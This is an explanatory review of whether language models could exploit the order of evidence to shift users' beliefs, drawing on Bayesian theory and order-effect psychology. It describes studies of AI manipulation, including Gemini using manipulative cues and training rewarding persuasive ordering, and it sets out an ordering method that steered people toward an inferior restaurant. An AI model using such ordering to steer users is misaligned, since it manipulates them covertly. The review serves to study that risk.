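# Do language models exploit the order in which they present evidence to shift users' beliefs?

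## What would it mean for a model to exploit the order of evidence?

An order effect is a difference in a person's final judgment caused only by the sequence in which the same evidence arrives. Psychologists have documented such effects in jurors, in physicians and in people forming an impression of a stranger. Order effects could also arise when people consult language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about treatments, purchases and votes, because every answer has to put its points in some order. A model could say only true things, leave nothing out, and still shift the user's conclusion by what it puts first or last. Few researchers have tested whether models do this, and most of the relevant experiments study how people or models respond to evidence they read.

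Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a tablet that prevents migraine (the tablet and its figures are invented). The model might answer:

> It prevents about two migraines a month. It starts to work within four weeks. It costs very little. It makes one user in ten drowsy. It requires a blood test twice a year. It is unsafe in pregnancy.

Or it might answer:

> It makes one user in ten drowsy. It requires a blood test twice a year. It is unsafe in pregnancy. It prevents about two migraines a month. It starts to work within four weeks. It costs very little.

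Both answers contain the same six sentences, all of them accurate. If people who read the benefits-first answer view the tablet more favorably than people who read the risks-first answer, the earlier points had more influence on their judgment, which psychologists call primacy. If they view it less favorably, the later points had more influence, which is called recency. *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, a study of how people judge causes, uses the two terms in this sense. The terms also describe people's tendency to recall the first and last items of a list best, but a reader can remember a point well without giving it much weight.

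### What Bayes' rule implies about order

Whether primacy or recency is a mistake depends on how a reader should use the six points. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which specifies how far evidence should move a belief. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the current odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

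If a reader starts at even odds (1 to 1) that the tablet is right for this user, an item with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An item with a ratio of 1/4 then returns them to 1 to 1. In the opposite order, the odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20%, and then return to 1 to 1. If each of the three benefits had a ratio of 4, each of the three risks had a ratio of 1/4, and all six were independent, a reader of the benefits-first answer would be at 64 to 1 after three items and a reader of the risks-first answer would be at 1 to 64. Both would be back at even odds after all six.

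Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, proves in general that the order of updates doesn't change the final probabilities. Each update multiplies the probability of each possibility by a number for how well it fits the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to one, and multiplication gives the same product in any order. In one of Jacobs's examples, two bird counts a year apart lead to the same estimate of the local mix of species whichever count comes first. In *Evidence Order Bias*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says that beliefs should depend on the set of evidence a person has, so a rational judge should not care which party speaks first. Hanson allows for noise, and asks only that beliefs not depend on order "in substantial and predictable ways". Predictability matters here because a writer can only exploit an order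 effect if the writer, or a training process, can anticipate its direction.

The result rests on assumptions that a reader may not meet. One is that the reader gets to the end. Someone who stops after three sentences is left at 64 to 1 or 1 to 64, depending on the order, without making any error in reasoning. Another is that the reader accounts for overlap. If two of the benefits come from the same trial, whichever comes second should count for less, and the totals agree across orders only for a reader who notices the overlap.

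The reader must also treat each item as a reason to change a probability by some amount, not as an instruction to set it at a particular value. Under Jeffrey's rule, which philosophers use for uncertain evidence, an experience directly sets a new probability for a proposition. *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* (2019) notes that the result can depend on the order of the updates. For example, if one remark leads a reader to set the probability at 70% and another leads them to set it at 40%, they end up with whichever figure came last.

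Order can also matter when a reader gives too little weight to earlier beliefs. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, a study of people inferring a hidden box from a run of coloured beads, uses a model in which a person can underweight either the prior belief or the new evidence. Suppose the reader gives the old belief half its proper weight, which means taking the square root of the current odds before each update. After the favourable item the odds are 4 to 1. They shrink to 2 to 1 before the next update, and the unfavourable item takes them to 1 to 2, or 33%. In the opposite order the reader ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, so the later item has more influence even though the evidence is exactly balanced. This is a recency effect. A reader who instead gives every new item half its weight returns to even odds in either order. Errors in weighing evidence therefore make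 a reader vulnerable to ordering only if they affect early and late items differently.

### When position is itself evidence

The proof in *Meta-analysis of Bayesian analyses* also assumes exchangeability, which means roughly that shuffling the items would not change their joint probability. Ordinary writing often violates this assumption because writers choose the order for a reason. For example, news reporters and many doctors start with what matters most.

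Suppose the answer about the tablet comes from a doctor who knows whether it suits the patient, and that such doctors open with the benefits in 80% of cases where the tablet is suitable and 20% of cases where it is not. Opening with the benefits is then itself evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4. The six points cancel as before, but the patient should end with odds of 4 to 1 that the tablet is suitable after the benefits-first answer, and 1 to 4 after the risks-first one. The patient is right to take the order into account because it carries information about whether the tablet is suitable.

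Human readers do seem to reason like this. Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a Social Context*, describes seven studies by Krosnick, Li and Lehman in which people received a general statistic and a particular story that pointed the other way. Readers used the statistic more when it came after the story. In one study, the effect largely disappeared when the experimenters told participants that the order was random, which is hard to explain if the last item was just fresher in memory. In another, participants filled in the blanks in a conversation about buying a car, where a magazine survey favoured Saabs over Volvos and a brother-in-law's bad luck counted against Saabs. Most assumed the speaker had bought whichever car the second remark favoured. These results reflect a convention that speakers save the important point for last. News reporters put it first, so we can't assume in advance which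 position a reader will treat as important.

Order can also change what sentences mean together. Jacobs gives the example of "Alice is sick" followed by "Bob visits Alice". Bob sounds kind in that order, but in the reverse order he may sound like the cause of Alice's illness. A fair test of an order effect therefore needs items that mean the same thing in any position, as the six sentences about the tablet more or less do.

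It is unclear what readers can infer from the order in which a language model presents evidence. If a chatbot puts benefits first because a template does, the position carries no information about the tablet, and a reader who interprets it as they would a person's choice will be misled even though their reasoning is normal. Readers may stop interpreting order this way when they know a machine is involved. In an experiment Schwarz describes, participants read a description of a man drawn from a group in which 30% were engineers. They put the probability that he was an engineer at .76 when they believed a psychologist had written the description, and at .40 when they believed a computer had assembled the same sentences at random. A chatbot that answers in fluent prose looks much more like a speaker with something in mind than that computer did, so I expect readers to treat it more like the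 psychologist, but the experiment does not establish this.

### Output order and input-order sensitivity

Output order is the sequence in which a model places evidence, arguments or options in its answer. Input-order sensitivity is a change in the model's output caused by reordering the material it is given. Researchers have studied input-order sensitivity far more, and the two are easy to confuse because the words "primacy" and "recency" appear in research on both.

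*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) used language models as judges in legal disputes and found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. To check that this was more than random variation, it also measured how consistent the same models were when they saw no arguments. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses a finer measure, placing the same piece of evidence first or in a later position and comparing the beliefs the model then states. Both papers show how order affects a model that reads evidence, but not how a model arranges an answer for a person. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) makes a similar distinction between biases in a model's own behaviour and the changes its text makes to the content that people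 go on to read.

### Three claims inside one question

To say that models exploit order to shift users' beliefs is to make at least three claims, each of which an experiment could test separately:

1. The output order is systematic. Over many answers, certain kinds of point come early or late more often than chance would produce.
2. The order follows a conclusion, either one the model favours (the verdict it gives when a user asks for one) or one that somebody has instructed it to argue for.
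3. The order changes what readers believe, compared with the same points in another order.

The order in which a model presents evidence can shift readers' beliefs without depending on the model's conclusion, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model lists benefits before risks for every medicine, including those it advises against. Its order doesn't depend on its conclusion, but it might still make readers more favourable to medicines in general. Another model might put the risks first only when it advises against a medicine. That order does depend on its conclusion, but it wouldn't change readers' beliefs if they weighed every point equally and inferred nothing from its position.

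There is some evidence from related work that a model's use of manipulative techniques should be measured separately from their effect on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read static cards. In the conversations about public policy, the researchers counted eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. The cues appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when its instructions told it to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal to pursue. Both versions influenced people more than the cards did on several measures, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two in how much they influenced people on policy. In finance and health, the explicit instruction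 did increase the model's influence on some measures. None of the eight cues concerns order, so the study doesn't directly test whether models exploit it, but it suggests that inferring an effect on readers from a pattern in the text is risky.

### Accidental, rewarded and deliberate ordering

Even if all three claims were true of some model, they would not explain why it orders evidence that way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes how an AI system can come to manipulate people without its designers intending it, and its distinctions also apply to the order of evidence.

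Accidental ordering has causes unrelated to its effect on the reader. The model may follow the layout of the drug leaflets in its training text, or repeat the sequence of the documents it has just read. Imitation of manipulative writing is a borderline case. Carroll and colleagues point out that models learn from human writing that is sometimes manipulative. A model that imitates sales copy will reproduce an order that a copywriter chose because it sells. I would still call this accidental, since nothing in the model's training selected the order for its effect, though the effect on the reader would be the same.

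Rewarded ordering occurs when training favours an order because of its effect on people. Developers train models partly on human approval. If raters score an answer higher when it convinces them, and benefits-first answers are more convincing, training will make benefits-first answers more common. This can happen without the model planning it. But if raters prefer that order because it is easier to follow, the model has learned a style and is not exploiting the order. Carroll and colleagues add that an incentive to exploit order does not necessarily produce the behaviour, because training may be too short or the data too limited for the model to find it.

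A model orders evidence deliberately only if it picks the order to bring about a belief. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention without speculation about a machine's inner life. An agent intends an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce that outcome too. For example, people water plants to make them grow, and would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. Likewise, a model that opens with the benefits so that the user will take the tablet should lose its preference for that order once the user is certain to take the tablet regardless.

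Ward and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model urged the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model answered the question about aspirin, which suggests that the original reply was aimed at getting help. Another of their examples shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added "I already know how to make C-4". A naive application of the definition implies that the model had intended to teach the user to make a bomb. A likelier explanation, which Ward and colleagues consider, is that the added sentence made it clear that the text was about explosives. Telling a model that a user has already decided about a tablet could likewise change its answer for reasons unrelated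 to what it intended.

A model exploits order when its ordering is deliberate or was rewarded in training, but not when it is accidental. This definition is broader than some definitions of manipulation. For example, Carroll and colleagues quote a definition from the philosopher Daniel Susser and co-authors that requires influence to be both intentional and covert, which would exclude an order that training had merely rewarded. The covertness condition is easier to meet, because a user who reads the benefits-first answer cannot see the risks-first answer that the model could have written from the same six sentences.

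## When does the order of evidence change what people conclude?

Psychologists have run experiments on order effects since the 1920s. Some found primacy, some found recency and some found no effect, so most of the theoretical work in this field is about predicting which of these will occur. In the experiments in this section, people read or heard evidence that other people had written or chosen, then judged it. None of the experiments used text written by a language model. The results are relevant to chatbots because they show how people respond to the order of evidence, whatever produced that order.

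### The rise and fall of a law of primacy

In 1925 the psychologist Frederick Hansen Lund gave college students a document that supported one side of a controversial issue, then one that supported the other. Whichever document the students read first influenced their opinions more. Lund called this the law of primacy in persuasion, and other psychologists generally accepted it for the next 25 years.

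In 1946, Solomon Asch found a primacy effect in people's impressions of others. One group heard a person described as "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and another heard the same words in reverse order. The group that heard the flattering words first formed a better impression. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* cites two other studies with the same pattern.

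Asch thought that the early words changed the meaning of the later ones. For example, "critical" might suggest good judgment in someone intelligent and fault-finding in someone envious. Norman Anderson, who studied how people combine pieces of information, had a simpler explanation, that people's attention fades as a list goes on. *Number averaging behavior* (1970) gives his account some support. In two experiments, participants saw a series of numbers one at a time and guessed the average after the last one. The earlier numbers influenced the guesses much more than the later ones. A 7 doesn't mean something different because a 3 came before it, so a change of meaning can't explain this result, although it may still contribute when the items are words.

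In 1950 Cromwell contradicted Lund's law by finding that the later of two arguments was more persuasive. Anderson also found a recency effect in 1959, among people who made successive judgments as they received prosecution and defence evidence, and Furnham replicated the result in 1986. Studies of how people learn about causes have also had mixed results. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* describes an experiment by López and colleagues in which a symptom predicted a disease well in one half of the trials and poorly in the other. Participants rated the link as stronger when the trials in which the symptom predicted the disease well came last. But Yates and Curley (1986) found a primacy effect when they asked people to judge how closely two things varied together.

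Some of these differences depend on the reader. Lana (1961) gave some participants a long talk on an unfamiliar topic and gave others no introduction. Twelve days later, they all heard arguments for and against. Those who had heard the talk sided with whichever argument came first, and the others sided with the last. Haugtvedt and Petty (1992) compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who don't. An initial message persuaded both groups, but only those who don't enjoy it changed their minds after a weaker opposing message. Petty and co-authors (2001) found the same pattern when they presented the arguments in distinct chunks, but the reverse when they didn't.

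### The belief-adjustment model

The most influential attempt to predict these results is the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. It treats a person's current belief as an anchor that each new item of evidence moves by a weighted amount:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[s(x_k) - R]$$

Here $S_k$ is the belief after $k$ items, on a scale from 0 to 1. $s(x_k)$ is how strongly the person thinks the new item counts for or against the claim, from −1 to +1, and $R$ is the reference point they compare it with. When people weigh evidence for and against a claim, $R$ is usually 0, so any favourable item raises the belief and any unfavourable item lowers it.

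The order effect comes from the weight $w_k$, which depends on the current belief. For an unfavourable item, the weight is a sensitivity $\alpha$ multiplied by $S_{k-1}$, the distance the belief could still fall. For a favourable item, it is a sensitivity $\beta$ multiplied by $1 - S_{k-1}$, the distance it could still rise. As Burns, Pothos and White (2025) explain in *Dwelling on the bad*, a supporting argument has little effect on someone who already has a fairly positive impression, but an opposing argument can lower that impression a lot.

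Suppose a reader starts at 0.5, has a sensitivity of 0.5 to both kinds of evidence, and receives one item of strength +0.6 and one of strength −0.6. If the favourable item comes first:

- The belief rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15, to 0.65.
- It then falls by 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.195, to 0.455.

If the unfavourable item comes first:

- The belief falls by 0.15, to 0.35.
- It then rises by 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.195, to 0.545.

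The later item has more effect on the final belief in both cases. The items are equally strong, but the first moves the belief away from the middle, which gives the second more room to move it back. A reader who followed Bayes' rule and thought the items equally informative would end at 0.5 in either order.

The two endings differ by 0.09 wherever the reader starts. Each item's strength multiplied by the reader's sensitivity to it is 0.3, and the difference is the product of these two values, 0.3 × 0.3. An experiment could test two predictions from this. First, the order effect should grow quickly as the conflicting items get stronger, from 0.01 with items of ±0.2 to 0.25 with items of ±1. Second, order should not matter when all the items point the same way. A reader who starts at 0.5 and receives items of +0.6 and +0.2 ends at 0.685 whichever comes first.

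Neglect of earlier beliefs, described in section 1, also produces recency. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* tests for this by comparing sequences of up to eight beads where the more common colour appears mostly early with ones where it appears mostly late. When all the evidence points the same way, a reader who neglects earlier beliefs will be more convinced by a weak item followed by a strong one than by the reverse order, whereas the other explanation, the belief-adjustment model with $R = 0$, predicts no difference.

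### Judging after each item or once at the end

The example assumes that the reader revises their belief after every item. Hogarth and Einhorn called this step-by-step judging, and contrasted it with end-of-sequence judging, in which a person takes in all the items before forming an opinion. Which of the two a person uses is called the response mode. In the end-of-sequence version of the model, the first item sets the anchor, and the person combines the remaining items into one adjustment. The first item therefore has the most influence, an effect called primacy.

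In the migraine tablet example from section 1, putting the benefits first can make the tablet look worse to one reader and better to another, even with the same six sentences and the same model. Suppose each of the three benefits has a strength of +0.6, each of the three risks has a strength of −0.6, and the reader is as sensitive as before. If the reader updates step by step, their belief rises to 0.83 and then falls to 0.28 when the benefits come first, but ends at 0.72 when the risks come first. If the reader instead judges once at the end, using the first sentence as an anchor and averaging the other five, their belief ends at 0.61 with the benefits first and 0.39 with the risks first.

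Hogarth and Einhorn also expected the length and complexity of the evidence to matter. Their predictions for a mixture of favourable and unfavourable evidence are roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Judging after each item | Judging once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Primacy | Primacy |

A short series has up to about a dozen items. Evidence is simple if each item is a single piece of information and the task is familiar, and complex if there is a lot to take in or the task is unfamiliar. Hogarth and Einhorn based their prediction for short, complex evidence on the assumption that it is hard to hold many details in memory and combine them at the end. They therefore expected people to update as they went along, even if nobody asked for their opinion until the end. In a long series, they expected people to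 become less responsive to new items, so the early ones would have more influence.

A user who reads a chatbot's whole answer before making up their mind is judging at the end of the sequence, while one who reacts to each point over several turns is closer to judging step by step. Most questions about medicine or law are complex for the person asking, so the model would predict recency for a short answer in either case, and primacy for a very long one. Anyone choosing an order to change someone's decision would have to guess how that person was reading.

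### How well the predictions hold

The model works best when people judge conflicting evidence one item at a time. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested it by comparing people who saw different orders and by comparing the same people's judgments across orders. Both comparisons showed recency when the items conflicted. The effect was larger when the conflicting items differed more in strength, as the algebra above implies. It persisted when participants received training meant to help them understand the task, so misunderstanding of the instructions is unlikely to explain it.

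Knowing how informative the evidence is does not seem to eliminate order effects either. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating* (1996), participants practised a realistic tactical decision task and gradually learned how often each cue went with each outcome. Order affected their decisions while they were learning, and it still affected their stated beliefs after they had learned most of the frequencies correctly.

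Some evidence suggests that the order of evidence affects experts too. Burns and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment by Bergus and co-authors in which medical professionals estimated the probability of a disease from a physical examination and a laboratory test. Their final estimates differed substantially depending on which they saw first. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005) reviews the many accounting studies that have used the model. In one of these, *The influence of information presentation order on professional tax judgment*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts asked tax professionals about ambiguous tax treatments, measuring how reasonable they judged a treatment separately from whether they would recommend it to a client.

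The order of evidence can change people's opinions without changing what they do. In a study of forensic evidence, Maegherman and co-authors (2022) found that later evidence had more influence on how likely people thought a suspect was to be guilty, but they found no such effect on how often people convicted. An experiment that measures only probability judgments could therefore overstate the practical effect of order.

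*Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) is the most direct test of response mode in law. Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people a criminal case loosely modelled on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose convictions for murdering her two baby sons an appeal court later overturned. Participants saw four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with either the prosecution's or the defence's first. Some gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after every piece, and others only after each block of four.

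Among people who judged each piece of evidence, the average final probability of guilt was 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Their verdicts also showed recency. Among people who judged whole blocks of evidence, order had no significant effect on either measure. With eight pieces of evidence, the task was short and complex by Hogarth and Einhorn's definitions, so the model predicted recency in both groups, but it was wrong about the group that judged whole blocks.

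In a second experiment, 93 participants judged the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's as a block. The average probability of guilt was 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence did, a difference that was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency arises when people process the latest evidence one piece at a time. The data are compatible with that, but also with a moderate order effect, because the reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points of primacy to about 15 points of recency.

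Qiao and Lagnado suggest that people who judged whole blocks of evidence built a story about what had happened, an idea they take from the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. Which side spoke first should matter less to someone who fits all the evidence into one coherent account. But Pennington and Hastie found that jurors' decisions changed when the evidence followed the order of the story instead of the order of the legal issues, because the story was then easier to construct. A chatbot that narrates events in the order they happened could have a similar effect even if it did not systematically put one side first.

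The experiment also suggests why later evidence had more influence. At each stage, Qiao and Lagnado asked participants how likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and how likely it would be if the defendant were innocent. They used Bayes' rule to calculate what each participant should believe. Participants who judged the evidence piece by piece generally came close to these predictions, yet the order still changed their final judgments. If they combined the evidence more or less correctly, the order must have changed how strong they thought some of it was. Later evidence would have to seem stronger, which is the opposite of leader-supporting distortion, the tendency to read new information as more favourable to the leading option than it is. This inference is tentative because finding no significant difference between the participants' judgments and the predictions does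 not prove that they matched.

Asking people for an opinion partway through may weaken the influence of earlier evidence. Burns and colleagues describe two sets of experiments in which people saw one item and then another of the opposite kind. The first item had less influence on their final rating if they rated it before seeing the second. That would help explain why step-by-step judging tends to produce recency. However, *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an experiment in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that influenced their final one. People may be able to set aside a single item after rating it but feel committed to a position after giving a verdict, although none of these experiments tests this explanation.

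Other results fit the model less well. Qiao and Lagnado list legal studies in which people showed recency even though they judged only at the end. In one of these, by Costabile and Klein (2005), more participants voted to convict when a crucial piece of incriminating evidence came from the last witness than when it came from the first. Other legal studies found primacy. Wells and co-authors (1985) found that people were more likely to acquit when the defence presented its case early. In a sports study that only partly fits the model, Smith, Greenlees and Manley (2009) showed people videos of an ultimate Frisbee player whose performance either improved or got worse. People who rated the player's ability at the end showed primacy, as the model predicts for simple evidence, but people who rated each skill as they saw it showed no order effect, although the model predicts recency.

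It is hard to say how large order effects usually are, because there appears to be no meta-analysis that pools them across fields. A simple average would be misleading anyway, since primacy in some studies would cancel recency in others. *The Structure of Sequential Updating* (Sarnoff, 2025) cites the published version of Daniel Benjamin's review of belief-updating research, *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (2018), and describes the evidence on direction as mixed. Some studies find recency, while others find that people favour what they already believe. The 19-point difference in Qiao and Lagnado's experiment shows that the effect can be large, but it comes from about 80 people who had to state a belief eight times, which readers rarely do.

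### Bad news, weak openings and mixed studies

The model treats favourable and unfavourable items symmetrically if people are equally sensitive to both. Burns and colleagues reanalysed three published studies and ran two new experiments, and found that people are not equally sensitive. A negative item affected people's response to a later positive item more than a positive item affected their response to a later negative one. In one of the earlier studies, 299 people read an argument for changing some behaviour and an argument against it, and judged how likely an average American would be to make the change.

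Most studies of order would miss this asymmetry because they compare the two orders without also measuring how people respond to each item alone. The belief-adjustment model can produce the asymmetry only if the negative items are further from people's initial opinion. A rival family of models uses mathematics from quantum theory, in which measuring something changes it. In these models, answering one question changes the state of mind in which a person considers the next. Trueblood and Busemeyer (2011) found that a model of this kind fitted medical and jury data better than the belief-adjustment model did. But Burns and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict the extra influence of negative items either.

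Garnefeld and Steinhoff (2013) also found that order affects good and bad news differently. Participants read daily descriptions of an imaginary five-day hotel stay in which either the first or the last day stood out as good or bad. A bad last day reduced satisfaction more than a bad first day, while a good first day increased it more than a good last day. If that pattern held for the migraine tablet, the benefits-first answer would give more weight to both the benefits and the drawbacks, so it would be hard to predict which answer made the tablet look better overall.

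A favourable item can reduce belief if it is weaker than the audience expected. The reference point $R$ is one way to represent this. If a reader starts at 0.5 and counts only arguments stronger than 0.3 as support, an argument of strength +0.1 lowers the belief to 0.45. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) argue that people base these expectations on what they think the speaker is trying to do.

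Their experiment was a game with five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A judge had to decide whether the average length was more than five inches. Two contestants could see all the sticks, and each showed the judge one. The judge knew that one contestant would earn a reward if the verdict was "longer" and the other if it was "shorter". The 723 participants first predicted which stick each contestant would show, and then acted as the judge.

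About two-thirds of participants expected a contestant to show the strongest evidence available. When the first contestant showed them only weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick in support of "longer", their average belief in that contestant's side fell to about 35 on a 100-point scale. The remaining third, who did not expect this, stayed at about 50. Barnett and colleagues analysed only the judgment after the first stick, so they did not measure an order effect, but their result does show that people can use an opening point to judge the evidence they have not yet seen. A weak first point could hurt a chatbot's case if readers think of it as an advocate that leads with its best argument, but might help a little if they think of it as a neutral source.

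Users often ask chatbots about questions on which studies disagree, such as whether a supplement works. Schreiner et al. (2024), in *Time for an update*, tested how people without training in psychology respond to mixed results. They presented made-up hypotheses with a series of made-up study outcomes and measured beliefs before and after. People changed their beliefs more when there were more studies and when they trusted psychological science, and less when they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that Schreiner et al.'s participants often gave the most recent outcome the greatest weight. This suggests that a contrary study would change a reader's mind more at the end of a list than in the middle.

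### Most of the effect can come from a few people

An average order effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moves by 10 points, or that a few people move a lot and the rest don't move. Sarnoff's experiment can distinguish these cases because, unusually, it gave the same people the same evidence in several orders.

A computer picked one of two ten-card decks, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange, and participants had to work out which. The computer drew four cards, returning each to the deck before the next draw, and participants gave a probability for each deck after every card. More accurate answers earned more money on average. The cards already drawn stayed on the screen, so participants didn't need to remember them, and each card was equally informative wherever it appeared in the sequence. These features make the experiment a cleaner test of order than most studies that use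 prose, but also less like reading a language model's answer.

In one version, six of the ten cards in each deck were the majority colour. After three blue cards and one orange card, Bayes' rule gives a 69% chance that the deck is the blue one, and the average answer was almost exactly that. But answers were about 10 points lower when the orange card came last than when it came second or third, and those two positions differed by only about 1 point.

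The belief-adjustment model doesn't predict this pattern. Under the model, an item's influence should fade gradually as others follow it. With the sensitivities and strengths in the earlier example, a reader of three favourable items and one unfavourable item would end with a belief of 0.58 if the unfavourable item came last, 0.67 if third and 0.73 if second. In Sarnoff's data, the orange card's influence was unusually large while it was the latest card and returned to normal as soon as a blue card followed. Kieren and co-authors (2025) found a similar overreaction to a signal that broke a streak, also followed by a correction.

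Most participants didn't overreact. Sarnoff used a statistical method to sort them into two groups by their answers. In the version just described, 14 of 47 people showed strong order dependence, and their answers were 38 points lower when the orange card came last. Many of them then favoured the orange deck, even though three of the four cards were blue. The other 33 showed no order effect. A 38-point effect in 30% of people averages about 11 points across the whole group, so this minority accounts for essentially all of the average effect. In a version where eight of the ten cards were the majority colour, 11 of 48 people were order-dependent.

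The 38-point figure is probably somewhat too high, because Sarnoff sorted people using the same answers that the figure summarises. The split itself is more convincing, because people who overreacted to a conflicting third card also tended to overreact to a conflicting fourth card in a different sequence (correlation 0.72). Sarnoff excluded participants who made clear mistakes, such as moving their belief in the wrong direction, in at least half of their decisions, so the proportions might differ among less careful people.

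Sarnoff also tested the assumption, shared by the belief-adjustment model and many others, that a person's current belief summarises everything they have learned so far. If that is true, someone who has reached 70% after several cards should react to the next card just as someone who starts at 70% would. Sarnoff gave participants separate problems with a stated starting probability and a single card, and their answers differed from those they had given when they reached the same probability themselves. Among the people who showed no order effect, answers after three blue cards and then an orange one were 13 points higher in the full sequence than in the matching single-card problem.

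These people may have been keeping a rough count of the cards. A count comes out the same in any order, which would explain why the position of the orange card didn't affect them. Counting would also make them sensitive to how much evidence they had seen. One blue card supports the blue deck as much as two blue cards and an orange one, but participants were 4 to 10 points more confident when they had seen more cards, even after Sarnoff adjusted for their starting beliefs. A writer trying to influence readers like these would gain little from reordering the points in an answer, but might gain something from adding more.

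## Can someone pick an order that changes another person's decision?

Someone who wants to steer a reader by ordering evidence has to predict which order will favour their side. That looks difficult, because the experiments in section 2 found primacy in some settings and recency in others. J. Edward Russo, Kurt Carlson and Margaret Meloy managed it in *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2006), but they knew each reader's preferences in detail. In all of this section's experiments, human researchers arranged the evidence for human readers.

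### Getting people to choose the worse restaurant

In the first session, each participant chose between two restaurants, A and B. If the participant chose A, they then compared B with a third restaurant, C, and adjusted C's description until B and C seemed equally attractive. The researchers could therefore expect the participant to prefer A to the adjusted C, even though the participant had not yet compared the two directly.

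Two weeks later, the participant chose between A and the adjusted C. Perfors describes how the researchers ordered the attributes in *Making bad choices, again*, a 2007 blog post about the experiment. They put the attribute that most favoured the inferior restaurant first, to make that restaurant the early favourite, and the one that favoured it second most last, to benefit from any recency effect. The others went in the middle, where the researchers combined the points that most favoured the better restaurant with neutral or weaker ones. People want different things from a restaurant, so the researchers worked out a separate order for each participant. For example, one person might have read about the parking first, and another about the menu.

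As a control, participants also chose between two restaurants from a different set of three, whose attributes the researchers had not arranged to favour either one. In this pair, 41% chose the inferior restaurant, meaning the one that was worse according to their earlier answers. With the arranged order, 62% did so according to the Stanford Center on Longevity's summary of *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, or 61% according to Perfors, an increase of about 20 points.

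Those who chose the inferior restaurant were as confident as those who chose the better one. (Perfors reports that they were more confident, but the paper's abstract describes confidence as equal.) The researchers also asked participants whether they had interpreted new information as favouring the restaurant that was ahead, but their answers were unrelated to how much they had done so. A reader who can't detect this bias in themselves is unlikely to correct for it.

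Participants chose the "inferior" restaurant in the control pair 41% of the time, which makes it doubtful that it was really inferior for everyone. If their preferences had been firm, almost nobody should have chosen it. But what someone wants from a restaurant can change with their mood, especially over two weeks. The matching task could also go wrong, since a participant who improved C slightly too much might have made it as good as A.

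This objection weakens the claim that the order made people act against their own preferences, but it doesn't explain the 20-point increase, because unstable preferences should have affected the control pair too. If the two pairs were otherwise comparable, the order changed the decision of roughly a third of the people who would have chosen the better restaurant. The results are consistent with order changing a decision when the preference is weak, but they don't show that it can do so when the preference is strong.

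Besides changing the order, the researchers merged nine attributes into six units, partly to stop participants recognising the restaurants. They chose the groupings to make the better restaurant's advantages less noticeable, so some of the increase may come from the grouping. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the strong opening from that of the strong ending.

### How an early lead sustains itself

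Russo and his co-authors attribute the result to leader-supporting distortion. Once the first item puts one option ahead, the person reads the next item as slightly better for that option than they otherwise would, which increases the lead. When strong evidence for the other option arrives, it has a larger lead to overcome, and the person also underestimates its strength.

To measure this distortion, researchers ask people who are making a choice to rate how far each new item favours one option over the other, then compare the ratings with those of a control group. *The distortion of information during decisions* (Russo, Medvec and Meloy, 1996) found the distortion both in people who started with a preference and in people who developed one as they read. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) found that it also occurs when people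 evaluate one product with no rival, as in the migraine tablet example from section 1.

*Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* (2018) explains why this conflicts with Bayes' rule, which requires the prior belief and the new evidence to contribute independently. Under leader-supporting distortion, the prior belief changes how strong the new evidence seems, so the reader in effect counts the prior twice.

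Suppose a reader treats every item as 1.5 times as favourable to the current leader as it really is. The reader starts at even odds and sees a strong item for one side (a likelihood ratio of 4), two neutral items, and an equally strong item for the other side (a ratio of 1/4). The first item escapes distortion because nothing is leading yet. The odds in favour of the claim then develop as follows:

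| After reading | Favourable item first | Unfavourable item first |
|---|---|---|
| First strong item | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Neutral item | 6 to 1 | 1 to 6 |
| Neutral item | 9 to 1 | 1 to 9 |
| Opposing strong item | 3.4 to 1 (77%) | 1 to 3.4 (23%) |

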